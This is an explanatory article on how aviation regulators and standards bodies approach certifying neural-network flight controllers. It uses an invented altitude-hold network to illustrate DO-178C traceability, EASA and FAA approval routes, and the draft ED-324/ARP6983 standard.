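# Certifying learned flight controllers: how aviation assures control software that was trained rather than written

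## How flight software is certified and what training changes

A flight controller turns measurements of an aircraft's motion into movements of its control surfaces. On most modern aircraft it is software that reads the sensors, calculates commands and sends them out many times a second. Engineers usually arrange these calculations in nested loops. The fast inner loops keep the aircraft stable. If a gust lifts the nose, an inner loop moves the elevator (the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the aeroplane up and down) until the nose comes back. The slower outer loops hold a height or a path. For example, an altitude hold compares the current height with the height the pilot selected and passes the inner loop a new pitch target, perhaps a degree up or down.

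Engineers choose every step of the arithmetic in a conventional controller and can give a reason for each one. In a learned controller, a training algorithm sets the numbers used in the calculations, based on recorded data or simulated flights. The resulting program can be small and ordinary to run, but it is awkward to approve because aviation's approval process for software depends on engineers' reasons for each step.

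Certification is a regulator's finding that an aircraft's design meets the airworthiness rules. The main regulators here are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The company seeking the certificate supplies the evidence, usually by following a method that the regulator already accepts for the rule in question, called a "means of compliance". Regulators approve software only as part of the aircraft or equipment that carries it.

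### Severity, probability and assurance levels

Engineers start by listing the ways a system can fail and grading each of these "failure conditions" by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. For large aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) pairs each grade with a limit on how often the failure may happen, averaged over flight hours. Software gets an assurance level from A to E based on the failure condition it could cause or contribute to. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. *Beyond Tradition* (Ferreira Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) lists the number of objectives for each level.

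| Failure condition | Effect | Limit per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives | Of these, verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 43 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 41 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 34 |
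| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | 9 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | none | E | 0 | 0 |

The limits are orders of magnitude, and the figure for minor conditions is only a reference value that no applicant has to calculate.

The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from work on Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. This gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for severe accidents caused by all systems combined. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard to check that total was impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aeroplane had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

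The FAA uses that number only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, such as a worn pump, because engineers can measure how often pumps fail. A software mistake has no such rate. It is in the code from the first flight and gives the same wrong output every time the triggering inputs occur. Engineers can find design mistakes in simple equipment by testing every case. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Applicants may then use development assurance, which is planned and documented work to prevent mistakes and catch the ones that get in. The worse the possible effect, the more rigorous the work. The rule behind this guidance, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect in September 2024. It explicitly covers flight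 controls and brings the American criteria closer to EASA's.

For software, development assurance in practice means DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE finished in 2011. In Europe it is called ED-12C. EASA accepts it as a means of compliance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, and expects the applicant to satisfy every objective for the assigned level. An objective is something the developer has to show, such as that the software's requirements comply with those of the system around it, but the developer can largely choose how to show it. Ferreira Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that nothing in the standard rules out agile programming, although many in the industry believe it requires a fixed sequence of stages. By the same reading, nothing in it forbids training a network, but it is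 hard to meet the objectives with one.

The number of objectives drops by only nine between level A and level C, then by 36 between C and D. The second drop matters a good deal for neural networks, because much of it comes from objectives for detailed software requirements and source code. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) went through the objectives one at a time and found none of either kind at level D.

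### One requirement, down to code and back

Suppose an aeroplane has two independent height measurements. Its designers set a system requirement that altitude hold must not follow a faulty one. The software team refines this into a high-level requirement that the software must disengage altitude hold and alert the crew if the two measurements differ by more than 200 feet for one second (the figures here are invented). An engineer then writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from. Every 50 milliseconds, the software must subtract one height from the other. If the difference exceeds 200 feet in either direction, it must add one to a counter; otherwise it must set the counter to zero. When the counter reaches 20, it must clear the "engaged" flag and set the "alert" flag.

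A programmer turns this into half a dozen lines of source code, labelled with the requirement they implement, and a compiler turns the lines into object code, the form the aircraft's computer runs. A tester then writes test cases from the requirement, without using the code as a guide. If a difference of 201 feet lasts 20 cycles, the function must disengage on the twentieth. It must stay engaged if the same difference lasts 19 cycles and is followed by agreement, or if a difference of 199 feet lasts a minute. Each test is linked to its requirement, as each line of code is.

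Developers use these links, known as traceability, to find required functions that are missing from the code and code that no requirement calls for. The second problem is worse in some ways, because no test will be written to check that code. Developers also measure how much of the code the tests have exercised, which is called structural coverage.

In *Explicate ’78*, C. Michael Holloway and Patrick Graydon of NASA (2018) tried to work out from DO-178C itself why following the standard should produce safe software. They rebuilt it as an explicit argument, which is simplest at level D. There it rests on two premises, that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements and that the object code satisfies the high-level requirements. Both are necessary because code can meet its high-level requirements perfectly and still do the wrong thing if those requirements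 misstate what the system needed. Level C adds the low-level requirements and the software architecture to the argument, and levels B and A require someone independent to do more of the checking.

In their reconstruction, Holloway and Graydon repeatedly could find no stated reason, in the standard or its companion volume of explanations, why a given set of checks should be enough to support the conclusion drawn from it. This matters little for conventional software, because the method has a long track record. It matters more when a developer cannot supply one of the checks and wants to offer something else. The standard doesn't state how much confidence the missing check would have provided, so the developer and the regulator have to work it out between them.

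### Code that nobody typed

Aviation already has a process for certifying source code that no human wrote, so the lack of a human author is not in itself the problem with a learned controller. In model-based development, which Dmitriev and colleagues describe as common industry practice, a control engineer draws the controller as a diagram of gains, sums, filters and limiters, and a tool converts the diagram into source code. DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, covers this practice. The diagram can serve as the low-level requirements, in which case the written requirements the engineer worked from serve as the high-level ones. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) describes one such workflow, which combines generated components with hand-written low-level software and has a separate set of objectives for each.

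The developer can check the generated code much like handwritten code, or can qualify the generator, which means producing evidence that the tool can be trusted. Qualification still takes substantial work. According to *What is DO-178C?*, a page by AdaCore, which supplies programming tools for such software, the four higher qualification levels involve roughly the same activities as certifying software at levels A to D.

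Turning a trained network into code fits this scheme easily. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a study of a network that reads airport signs, aimed at level C and left the source-code objectives out of its analysis on the grounds that generating code from a network hardly differs from ordinary practice. Of the 23 objectives it did analyse, the developers met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network model instead of the final code, and justified the last five by pointing to protections elsewhere in the system. These results suggest that the code is the easy part, but the counts do not carry over to a flight controller, because a sign classifier does not move the aircraft's control surfaces.

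Control engineers include each block in a diagram for a reason. A limiter on the pitch command, for example, exists because a requirement caps pitch, and a reviewer who asks about it can be shown that requirement, with its number and date. A learned controller also has code, but no comparable record explains why each part of it is there.

### A controller made of 4,673 numbers

An invented example makes this concrete. Take an altitude hold for a passenger aeroplane in the form of a small neural network. It has six inputs: height error, vertical speed, pitch angle, pitch rate, airspeed and present elevator position. It has one output, an elevator command, so it does the work of the outer loop and of the inner loop together. Between input and output lie two "hidden" layers of 64 units each. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds the results together with one more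 number (a bias), and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. With the six inputs stacked into a vector x, the whole controller is

u = W₃ r(W₂ r(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where u is the elevator command, the W's are tables of weights, the b's are lists of biases, and r replaces every negative entry with zero.

The first layer has 6 × 64 weights and 64 biases, or 448 numbers. The second has 64 × 64 weights and 64 biases, or 4,160. The output has 64 weights and one bias, or 65. The total is 4,673, which is tiny by the standards of modern machine learning. A programmer could write the code in about twenty lines, and those lines would trace to a requirement to multiply these tables of numbers in this order, but the numbers in the tables determine the controller's behaviour.

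A conventional altitude hold, by contrast, might add up a gain times the height error, another gain times the vertical speed, and a few similar terms. A computer may have produced these gains too, if an engineer tuned them with an optimiser, but the effect of each one can be explained in a sentence. For example, raising the gain on height error makes the aeroplane return to its set height faster and overshoot more.

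The same test can be run on a weight in the middle of the network, such as the one from unit j in the first layer to unit i in the second. If an engineer increases this weight by a small amount δ and unit i stays on, the elevator command changes by δ × hⱼ × vᵢ, where hⱼ is the output of unit j and vᵢ is the weight from unit i to the elevator. Since hⱼ is a blend of all six inputs, this one weight affects the elevator command in climbs, descents, turbulence and smooth level flight, whenever both units are on. An engineer who adjusts it to fix an overshoot at low speed also changes the response in all those other conditions.

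The value of the weight means even less than that. If you double every weight and the bias going into a hidden unit, and halve every weight coming out of it, the elevator command stays the same for every possible input. It also stays the same if you swap two units in a layer along with their connections, and the units in each layer can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways. A controller that flies identically could have 0.62 in place of 0.31, or have the 0.31 in another row of the table, so no requirement could call for that particular value.

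Someone might still study the trained network and work out what groups of units do. That would be valuable, but it would describe what training happened to produce, whereas traceability links a requirement people agreed on beforehand to the part that implements it.

Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map trained weights to functions, and conclude that a network cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. A developer might try to get round this in two ways. The first is to declare the weights to be data, since DO-178C has a category for files that change a program's behaviour without changing its code. But the developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which is feasible for a short configuration table but which Dmitriev and colleagues judge impossible for a large network. The second is to trace the network's 4,673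 parameters as a block to the whole set of altitude-hold requirements. This would complete the paperwork, but the links would be nearly useless. They would not help narrow down the cause of a failed test, and they would not reveal behaviour that nobody had asked for, because every parameter would already be traced to the requirements.

They propose training the network at system level, before the software process begins, and giving the finished network to the software team as its low-level requirements. This works at level D, where no objectives apply to low-level requirements, but the problem returns at level C, where such objectives do apply.

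### How training sets the numbers

Training begins with random weights and changes them a little at a time to improve a score. The two kinds of training that matter for flight control differ in where the score comes from.

Supervised learning uses examples with answers. For the altitude hold, each example would pair a set of six inputs with the elevator command from a trusted source, such as an existing autopilot or a calculation too slow to run on board. The score is an error, typically the average of (u − u*)² over all the examples, where u* is the trusted answer. The algorithm calculates which direction to adjust each weight to reduce the error, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times.

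Reinforcement learning trains a network without example answers to copy. The network controls a simulated aeroplane, and a formula calculates a reward at every step. One possible reward is −e² − λd², where e is the height error, d is the change in elevator position since the last step, and λ sets how heavily to penalise elevator movement. The algorithm searches by trial and error for network weights that give the largest total reward over a flight.

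With either method, people still specify something. In supervised learning they specify the examples, and the network will copy the teacher's bad habits along with the good ones. In reinforcement learning they specify a simulator and a reward, but neither is a requirement. A requirement such as "stay within 50 feet of the selected height" applies to every flight, whereas a controller can have a high average reward even if one flight in a thousand diverges.

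Because a network can do well on its training examples and badly elsewhere, developers hold some data back from training. They fit the weights on a training set, use a validation set to choose among designs, and keep a test set for a final check. (In aviation, "validation" means confirming that requirements are correct and complete, and the two meanings cause confusion in mixed teams.) A network has overfitted if it has in effect memorised its training data. It generalises if it performs well on new inputs of the kind it will receive in service, and it is robust, in the sense that matters most here, if small changes in its inputs cause only small changes in its output.

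When training ends, the developer can freeze the weights. In flight, the controller then performs only inference, which means evaluating the formula above, and identical inputs give identical outputs. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, although writers on certification often call machine learning probabilistic. For a frozen controller, the uncertainty is about how well it will perform on inputs that nobody has tried. A network can instead keep adjusting its weights in flight, but the controller in service then drifts away from the one the engineers tested. The FAA calls the frozen kind "learned" AI and the kind that keeps adjusting "learning" AI, and most certification work so far concerns learned AI.

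### The 2021 statement of concerns

A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International compared existing aviation standards with the way people develop machine learning. SAE International published the result in April as AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and EUROCAE published it in May as ER-022, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). Warwick reports in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the committee found existing standards inadequate for certifying safety-critical systems that contain AI and concluded that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance.

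Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, set out the concerns behind that verdict. The general concern is that the standards for systems, software and hardware did not provide for a specification made of data, or for the uncertainty that comes with one. Several specific concerns follow from the missing requirement. Capturing requirements, tracing them and writing down an explicit design become difficult when the behaviour comes from data. Unintended behaviour is harder to predict and detect. Designers and users may be unable to interpret or justify what the system does.

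Better insight into the weights would not remove the concern about training data. If the data for the altitude hold contained no flights with the centre of gravity near its rear limit, the network would still produce an elevator command there, and nothing in the code would show that no training data supported it. The last concern is integration. Developers describe a network's performance with statistics, such as how often its output is correct to within a given number of degrees, but the conventional systems around it are designed for definite behaviour. Somebody therefore has to decide what those systems may safely assume about the network's output.

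Dmitriev and colleagues point out that the statement contains no objective-by-objective review of the standards. When they did such a review for level D, they found that a frozen network could meet every applicable objective, provided the training took place at system level. "Not adequate" is therefore too sweeping for the least critical software, but it is fair from level C upwards, where the developer has to account for the low-level requirements and the network has none that a person can read.

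## Choosing the approval route

A developer who cannot trace a network's weights to requirements has to offer the regulator other evidence. As of December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has finished its rules on what that evidence should be, so applicants settle it with the regulator project by project. EASA starts from a long published list of objectives, while the FAA starts from the applicant's proposal. The FAA has accepted one such proposal, for a small network that advises pilots on cruising altitude. EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard that both regulators could accept.

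An applicant with a level D function has the least to negotiate, because a frozen network trained at system level can meet DO-178C at level D but runs into difficulty from level C upward.

### EASA's concept papers

EASA set up a task force on AI in October 2018 and published its first roadmap in February 2020. It has since set out what it expects from applicants in a series of "concept papers", written ahead of any rule. The first, in December 2021, covered machine learning that assists people, which EASA calls Level 1. Issue 2, in March 2024, added Level 2, where the system acts on its own under human oversight. These levels describe how much the human does and are unrelated to assurance levels A to E. The example altitude hold would be Level 2, because it moves the elevator itself while a pilot monitors it and can disconnect it.

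Issue 2 has no legal force of its own. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, and does not promise approval to anyone who follows it. It takes effect through individual projects. When a design has a novel feature that the existing specifications don't cover, EASA can add a "special condition" to the requirements for that design. The agency and the applicant then use a "certification review item" to record how the design will meet that condition. EASA has a special condition for machine learning that prescribes the guidance in the first concept paper. EASA reported in its second roadmap, from May 2023, that certification projects were already using the papers in this way. The guidance is therefore much less optional for those applicants than its formal status suggests.

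Under Issue 2, applicants first analyse the system's purpose, its safety and security risks and its ethical implications. They then give evidence about how they built the model, show that people can work with it properly, and add protection against the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain how the model works. The number of objectives they must meet depends on how critical the system is and how much it does on its own.

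Evidence about how the model was built replaces the missing trace from requirement to code. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned work of showing, with adequate confidence, that the developers found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required, generalises and is robust. For the altitude hold, the developer would declare the heights, speeds, weights and centre-of-gravity positions that the network has to handle, show that the training data cover them, and test the frozen network on data held back from training. The developer would also keep records linking the finished weights to the training run and data that produced them, which an investigator could use to find out which flights the network had learned from.

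Some objectives state what an applicant must show, but there is no accepted method yet for showing it. LM-04, for example, calls for a quantified bound on how well the model will perform on new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was still using MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning, to look for practical ways to demonstrate such bounds. EASA planned to fill such gaps from research, its discussions with applicants and the joint industry standard.

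### The limit on levels A and B

At first, EASA will not accept any items at level A or B in the machine-learning part of an application, according to guidance quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues. (An item is a piece of software or hardware with its own assurance level.) EASA also limits applications to models trained offline by supervised learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute these restrictions to a lack of operational experience and of accepted assurance techniques, and expect EASA to revisit them as the techniques improve.

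The developer can apply if a safety analysis finds that the worst failure condition the altitude hold can cause is major, which puts the network at level C, but not if it is hazardous, which puts the network at level B. The same network of 4,673 numbers could therefore be acceptable on one aeroplane and unacceptable on another, depending on what a wrong elevator command does to each. EASA allows no reduction in level for a network that is only a small part of a larger system.

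The restriction on training matters more for flight control than for most other uses. Supervised learning suits a network that recognises runways in photographs, because it needs labelled examples anyway. A controller can learn that way only if a trusted source of elevator commands already exists. The restriction would therefore allow an altitude hold that copies an existing autopilot but exclude one that learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

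A developer might try to get round this restriction by training one network with reinforcement learning, then using supervised learning to train a second to copy its commands. The second network would fit the wording of the restriction, but its behaviour would still come from a reward and a simulator, and EASA would have good reason to ask for evidence about both.

EASA does not seem to have had flight controllers much in mind. The aircraft examples in its Issue 2 guidance are a camera-based landing guide, a system that suggests radio frequencies, an automatic taxiing system and an imagined AI partner for the pilot. The taxiing system comes closest to a flight controller, but it works on the ground. Waller's EASA slides from November 2025, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, give a longer list, from spotting other aircraft to finding debris on runways. Most of these examples are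 computer vision, and none is a flight controller.

### Proposed Issue 3

EASA published a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which a program reasons from explicit facts and rules (EASA, 2026). It also adds Level 3, "advanced automation", where the human may be at a remote site or absent. Including reinforcement learning would remove one of the two barriers to a learned flight controller, but only once EASA settles the final text. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, lists reinforcement learning among the research topics at EASA's conference in Cologne that September.

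The other barrier is the limit on levels A and B. EASA's announcement does not mention assurance levels, and its extension to Level 3 does not imply that the limit has moved, because that scale measures autonomy rather than the severity of a failure. A parcel drone that flies itself over empty fields could be at Level 3 with no serious failure condition, and a stability controller could be at level A even with two pilots watching it. An applicant would therefore be wise to plan for level C or below.

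### The AI Act and the DS.AI specifications

EASA also has to write rules because of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, covering matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the law under which EASA operates, so that the European Commission has to take those requirements into account when it makes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. An applicant will therefore meet the Act's requirements through EASA's rules and does not need a separate approval under the Act.

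The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component, which should now cover only AI systems that could harm people's health or safety, or property. That probably changes nothing for a learned flight controller, which could plainly harm both people and property. It might matter for a system that only suggests ways to save fuel.

EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for consultation on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications, labelled DS.AI, cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they apply to supervised learning and unsupervised learning (finding patterns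 in data that come without answers), and EASA will later extend them to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI. The altitude hold is in much the same position as under Issue 2, because reinforcement learning is still not covered.

The proposal may set a different ceiling on criticality. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposal, EASA confirms that it is limiting the criticality of AI systems at first, and that safety-related systems may not keep learning in service. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post on a site about drone rules, the section on scope, DS.AI.010, excludes systems with the potential for catastrophic failure, and the assurance levels run from AL2 to AL6. If that is right, a system whose worst failure is hazardous could apply, whereas Issue 2 excludes level B as well. A blog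 post is weak evidence for such an important difference, so an applicant with a level B controller should check with EASA before spending money on this route.

The proposal can't be used on its own to approve a system. EASA wrote it as a general framework for every part of aviation, and a second proposal has to connect it to the rules for each part. In the terms of reference for the work, EASA lists regulations on aircrew, air traffic control, aerodromes and drone traffic, along with all the related certification specifications. When the first proposal came out, AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second was due in 2026. It had not been published by 10 September 2026. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and according to Ryan's report from Cologne, EASA had not yet published its responses.

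The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of the plan. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that give AI systems even limited operational authority where safety is critical. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such work and wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as everything else on board. Conventional autopilots already move the controls on their own, so the objection is strongest against black-box systems. Taken literally, the demand for equal standards would rule out a learned altitude hold at level C. EASA would instead require the same level of safety but accept different evidence for it.

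### Waiting for the first European approval

EASA has been close to its first approval of a machine-learning system for some time. Avionics International (2020) reported that the agency expected it by 2025 and had already received projects from industry. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, told a conference that the framework was ready for a Level 1 system to be certified in 2025 (Dubois, 2024). Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Soudain later spoke of early 2026 for a system that detects other aircraft.

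EASA's most recent account of its AI work mentions no approval. The agency prepared the paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 (EASA, 2026). It covers the roadmap, concept papers, rulemaking and research, and describes AI as moving from experiments into practical use. The omission does not prove that EASA has approved nothing, but a first approval would have been the obvious thing to tell other regulators.

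The candidates also inform the pilot rather than control the aeroplane. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names a system that warns the crew when the aeroplane is likely to run off the end of the runway, followed by traffic detection. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. The altitude hold is a Level 2 system, so although its developer already has guidance to follow, the first Level 2 approval is perhaps nine years away on that timetable.

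### The FAA's issue papers

The FAA started working on the subject around 2021, a few years after EASA. It wants to learn from real applications first and write general guidance afterwards, whereas EASA wants the guidance in place before it approves anything. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the FAA's approach "bottom-up". The FAA held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024.

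In the roadmap, the FAA asks applicants to use existing aviation processes wherever they still work and to propose something new only where they clearly don't. It advises starting with narrow, low-criticality functions, such as level D advice to pilots, and gaining experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. Its first approvals will cover only networks that don't change in service. An applicant must show that the AI is safe, and preferably that it improves on what aircraft can do today. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility stays with the people who design and develop it. It looks to industry standards for detailed methods, which committees can revise faster than a regulator can change its rules.

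These principles set no fixed ceiling like EASA's. An applicant with a level B controller could open a discussion with the FAA, but the FAA has said it does not want to start at the more critical end of the scale.

The FAA and the applicant would hold the discussion through an issue paper. In it, the FAA sets out a question that existing guidance doesn't answer for a particular project, then records both sides' positions and what they agree on. EASA's certification review item serves a similar purpose. The agreement covers how the applicant will show compliance. To get approval, the applicant still has to produce the evidence and the FAA has to accept it.

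### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The best-documented American example is Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that suggests the best altitude for an aeroplane to cruise at. A conventional algorithm can work this out but needs a lot of computing, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the case.

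Collins chose the function because its failure would do little harm. The network only makes recommendations, and a pilot decides whether to follow them, so the function was classed at level D. This let Collins and the FAA concentrate on what evidence a neural network needs.

Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, its intended use and its operating domain (the declared conditions in which it is meant to work). The paper also covered where the training data came from, how Collins had selected and prepared them, and which training tools and settings it had used. It included test results showing that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements and did what an advisory function of this kind must do.

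From this, the FAA and Collins agreed how these new kinds of evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness requirements. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. Collins could not provide less assurance for the network just because it was only one component of the software.

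The case shows that the FAA can fit a neural network into its existing process without a new rule, but it is a weak precedent for a controller that moves the elevator. At level D, Collins did not have to solve the problem of low-level requirements that keeps a network from meeting level C. The network also replaces a known algorithm, so its developers could in principle run that algorithm for any flight and compare the answers. An altitude hold that copied an existing autopilot would have a similar reference, but one trained by reinforcement learning would not.

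The two networks' errors also have different effects. If the adviser recommends 35,000 feet when 37,000 would have been better, the crew may notice and decline. If they accept, the aeroplane burns some extra fuel, but the error does not make the next recommendation worse. An altitude hold that runs every 50 milliseconds issues 72,000 elevator commands in an hour, and each one changes the height, pitch and speed that the network receives next. Small errors that would be harmless individually can build up into an oscillation. Accuracy on separate test cases is a sensible measure for the adviser, but a controller could score very well on it and still cause such an oscillation.

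An applicant could still follow the structure of the Collins white paper. The description of the operating domain carries over almost unchanged, and so does the account of the training data if the controller learned from examples. The performance section would instead need evidence about whole flights.

### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

The joint committee behind the 2021 statement of concerns has been working on a machine-learning counterpart to DO-178C, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the draft as it stood in about 2025.

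Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and testing up the right. The new standard joins two Vs into a W, the first for developing the model and the second for putting it on the aircraft.

For the altitude hold, engineers would begin the first V by setting requirements for the "machine learning constituent", which is the model and the data processing before and after it. Here that means the network, the code that scales its six inputs, and any code that limits the elevator command. The engineers would then collect data, divide them into training, validation and test sets, and train the network. They would finish the first V by checking the data and the trained network against the requirements.

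In the second V, a software team would turn the network into code under DO-178C, which the new standard leaves unchanged. If the network runs directly on a custom chip, the team would instead use DO-254, the equivalent standard for hardware. The engineers would then integrate the code with the rest of the system and confirm that the network still performs as it did after training. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that this check must come after integration, because tests of an individual item cannot establish that the network on the aircraft is faithful to the one the engineers trained.

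Dmitriev and colleagues also proposed handing the software team a finished network, but this approach had problems at level C. The W-shaped process can address them by setting separate requirements and checks for the data, the training and the model, so that the software team receives a network that others have already examined in detail.

The first release will cover only levels C and D. The committee, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on guidance for A or B. The planned publication date has also slipped, from mid-2026 in Bezzecchi and colleagues to the end of 2026 in ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a June workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems. Drafts have no official standing, so an applicant who builds a project around one risks the final text being different.

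After publication, the new standard will still need acceptance from the FAA and EASA. DO-178C has its standing because each agency issued a document accepting it. Both have reservations about the new standard. EASA worried that it would arrive too late to support the rules the agency has to write because of the AI Act. It also wants the standard to serve air traffic management as well as aircraft, to cover machine learning from end to end, and to reflect experience from a wide range of projects. The FAA thinks the draft relies too much on the development process and too little on the finished network.

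### Two approvals for one aeroplane

A manufacturer that sells passenger aeroplanes on both sides of the Atlantic needs both regulators to accept its altitude hold. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the regulators don't agree on a common process, applicants will have to do much of the certification work twice, and the cost would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. All three work for manufacturers, so they have an interest in a single approval, but duplicated work would still be expensive. Warwick, in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation*, attributes the difficulty of reaching agreement to the very different ways the EU and the United States make rules.

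In practice, the two regulators' approaches differ less than the labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" suggest. Under either regulator, an applicant in December 2026 negotiates a project-specific document. Both regulators want the network frozen and want to start with low-criticality functions. They also ask for much the same information at the outset. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific conference, EASA suggests that authorities have applicants describe the intended function, the operating limits, the human's role, the data, the validation evidence and the monitoring plans before anyone discusses detailed approval routes, and the Collins white paper covered most of these topics.

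Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that the FAA and EASA endorse the joint standard as soon as it is published. They also suggest that the agencies use their existing safety agreement to accept each other's findings on AI, run pilot projects together, and publish more detailed papers on common uses so that applicants know what to expect. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that the leaders of the two agencies will hold regular reviews to track certification pathways and flight-deck automation, though this still falls short of agreeing on a shared means of compliance.

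Until there is one, manufacturers can reduce the duplication by designing for the stricter regulator on each point. For the altitude hold, this would mean keeping the network at level C or below and training it on examples to satisfy EASA, and collecting plenty of evidence about the finished network to satisfy the FAA.

### Military aircraft and spacecraft

Military aircraft are outside this system. Armed forces generally approve their own, and the same organisation may order the aircraft, fly it and decide whether it is safe enough. In the United States, the services judge airworthiness against the criteria in MIL-HDBK-516, a Department of Defense handbook. They can also clear an aircraft for a limited purpose, such as a test programme with one aeroplane, a fixed block of airspace and a pilot on board who can switch the new controller off. A learned controller can therefore fly under military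 authority long before anyone could certify it for passengers. The clearance shows that an authority accepted the risk of those particular flights, which is much less than a civil certificate shows.

Spacecraft have no equivalent of an airworthiness certificate. The FAA licenses commercial launches and re-entries to protect the public, but whoever runs a mission decides which software controls the vehicle in orbit. NASA has its own software engineering requirements, which are stricter for crewed missions than for small experiments. An operator willing to risk losing an uncrewed satellite can try a learned controller without persuading an outside regulator that it is reliable.

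### The routes in December 2026

| Route | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C as it stands | Frozen networks at level D, trained at system level | Available |
| EASA concept paper Issue 2, through a special condition and review items | Levels 1 and 2; offline supervised learning; no level A or B items | In use on projects; EASA's September 2026 account mentions no approval |
| EASA proposed Issue 3 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3; no change to the A/B limit announced | Comments closed 12 August 2026 |
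| NPA 2025-07 (DS.AI) | Levels 1 and 2; supervised and unsupervised learning; limited criticality | Comments closed March 2026; responses pending in September |
| Second EASA proposal | Connects DS.AI to the rules for each part of aviation | Due in 2026; still to come in September |
| FAA issue paper | One project at a time; frozen networks; low criticality first | Available; method agreed for the Collins adviser at level D |
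| ED-324/ARP6983 | Levels C and D | Publication planned for the end of 2026; regulators have yet to endorse it |
| Military clearance | The service's own aircraft, often for a limited purpose | Available from each service |
| Space mission approval | The operator's own spacecraft | Decided by the operator; commercial launch and re-entry need a licence |

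## Classifying the hazard and writing the requirements

The approval routes available in December 2026 mostly lead to level C or D, so the designer of a learned altitude hold needs to know early which level the network will get. The level depends on how much control the network has over the elevator. Engineers determine it in a functional hazard assessment, where they list and grade the failure conditions.

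The engineers would normally then study how each component could cause those failures. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* warns that this is difficult for a learned system, because engineers may be unable to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance. The altitude hold is easier to analyse than most because it has only one output. The engineers can assume that it might send any elevator command at any time, for any reason. It could drive the elevator to its stop and keep it there (a "hard-over"), swing it back and forth, freeze it, or let the altitude drift.

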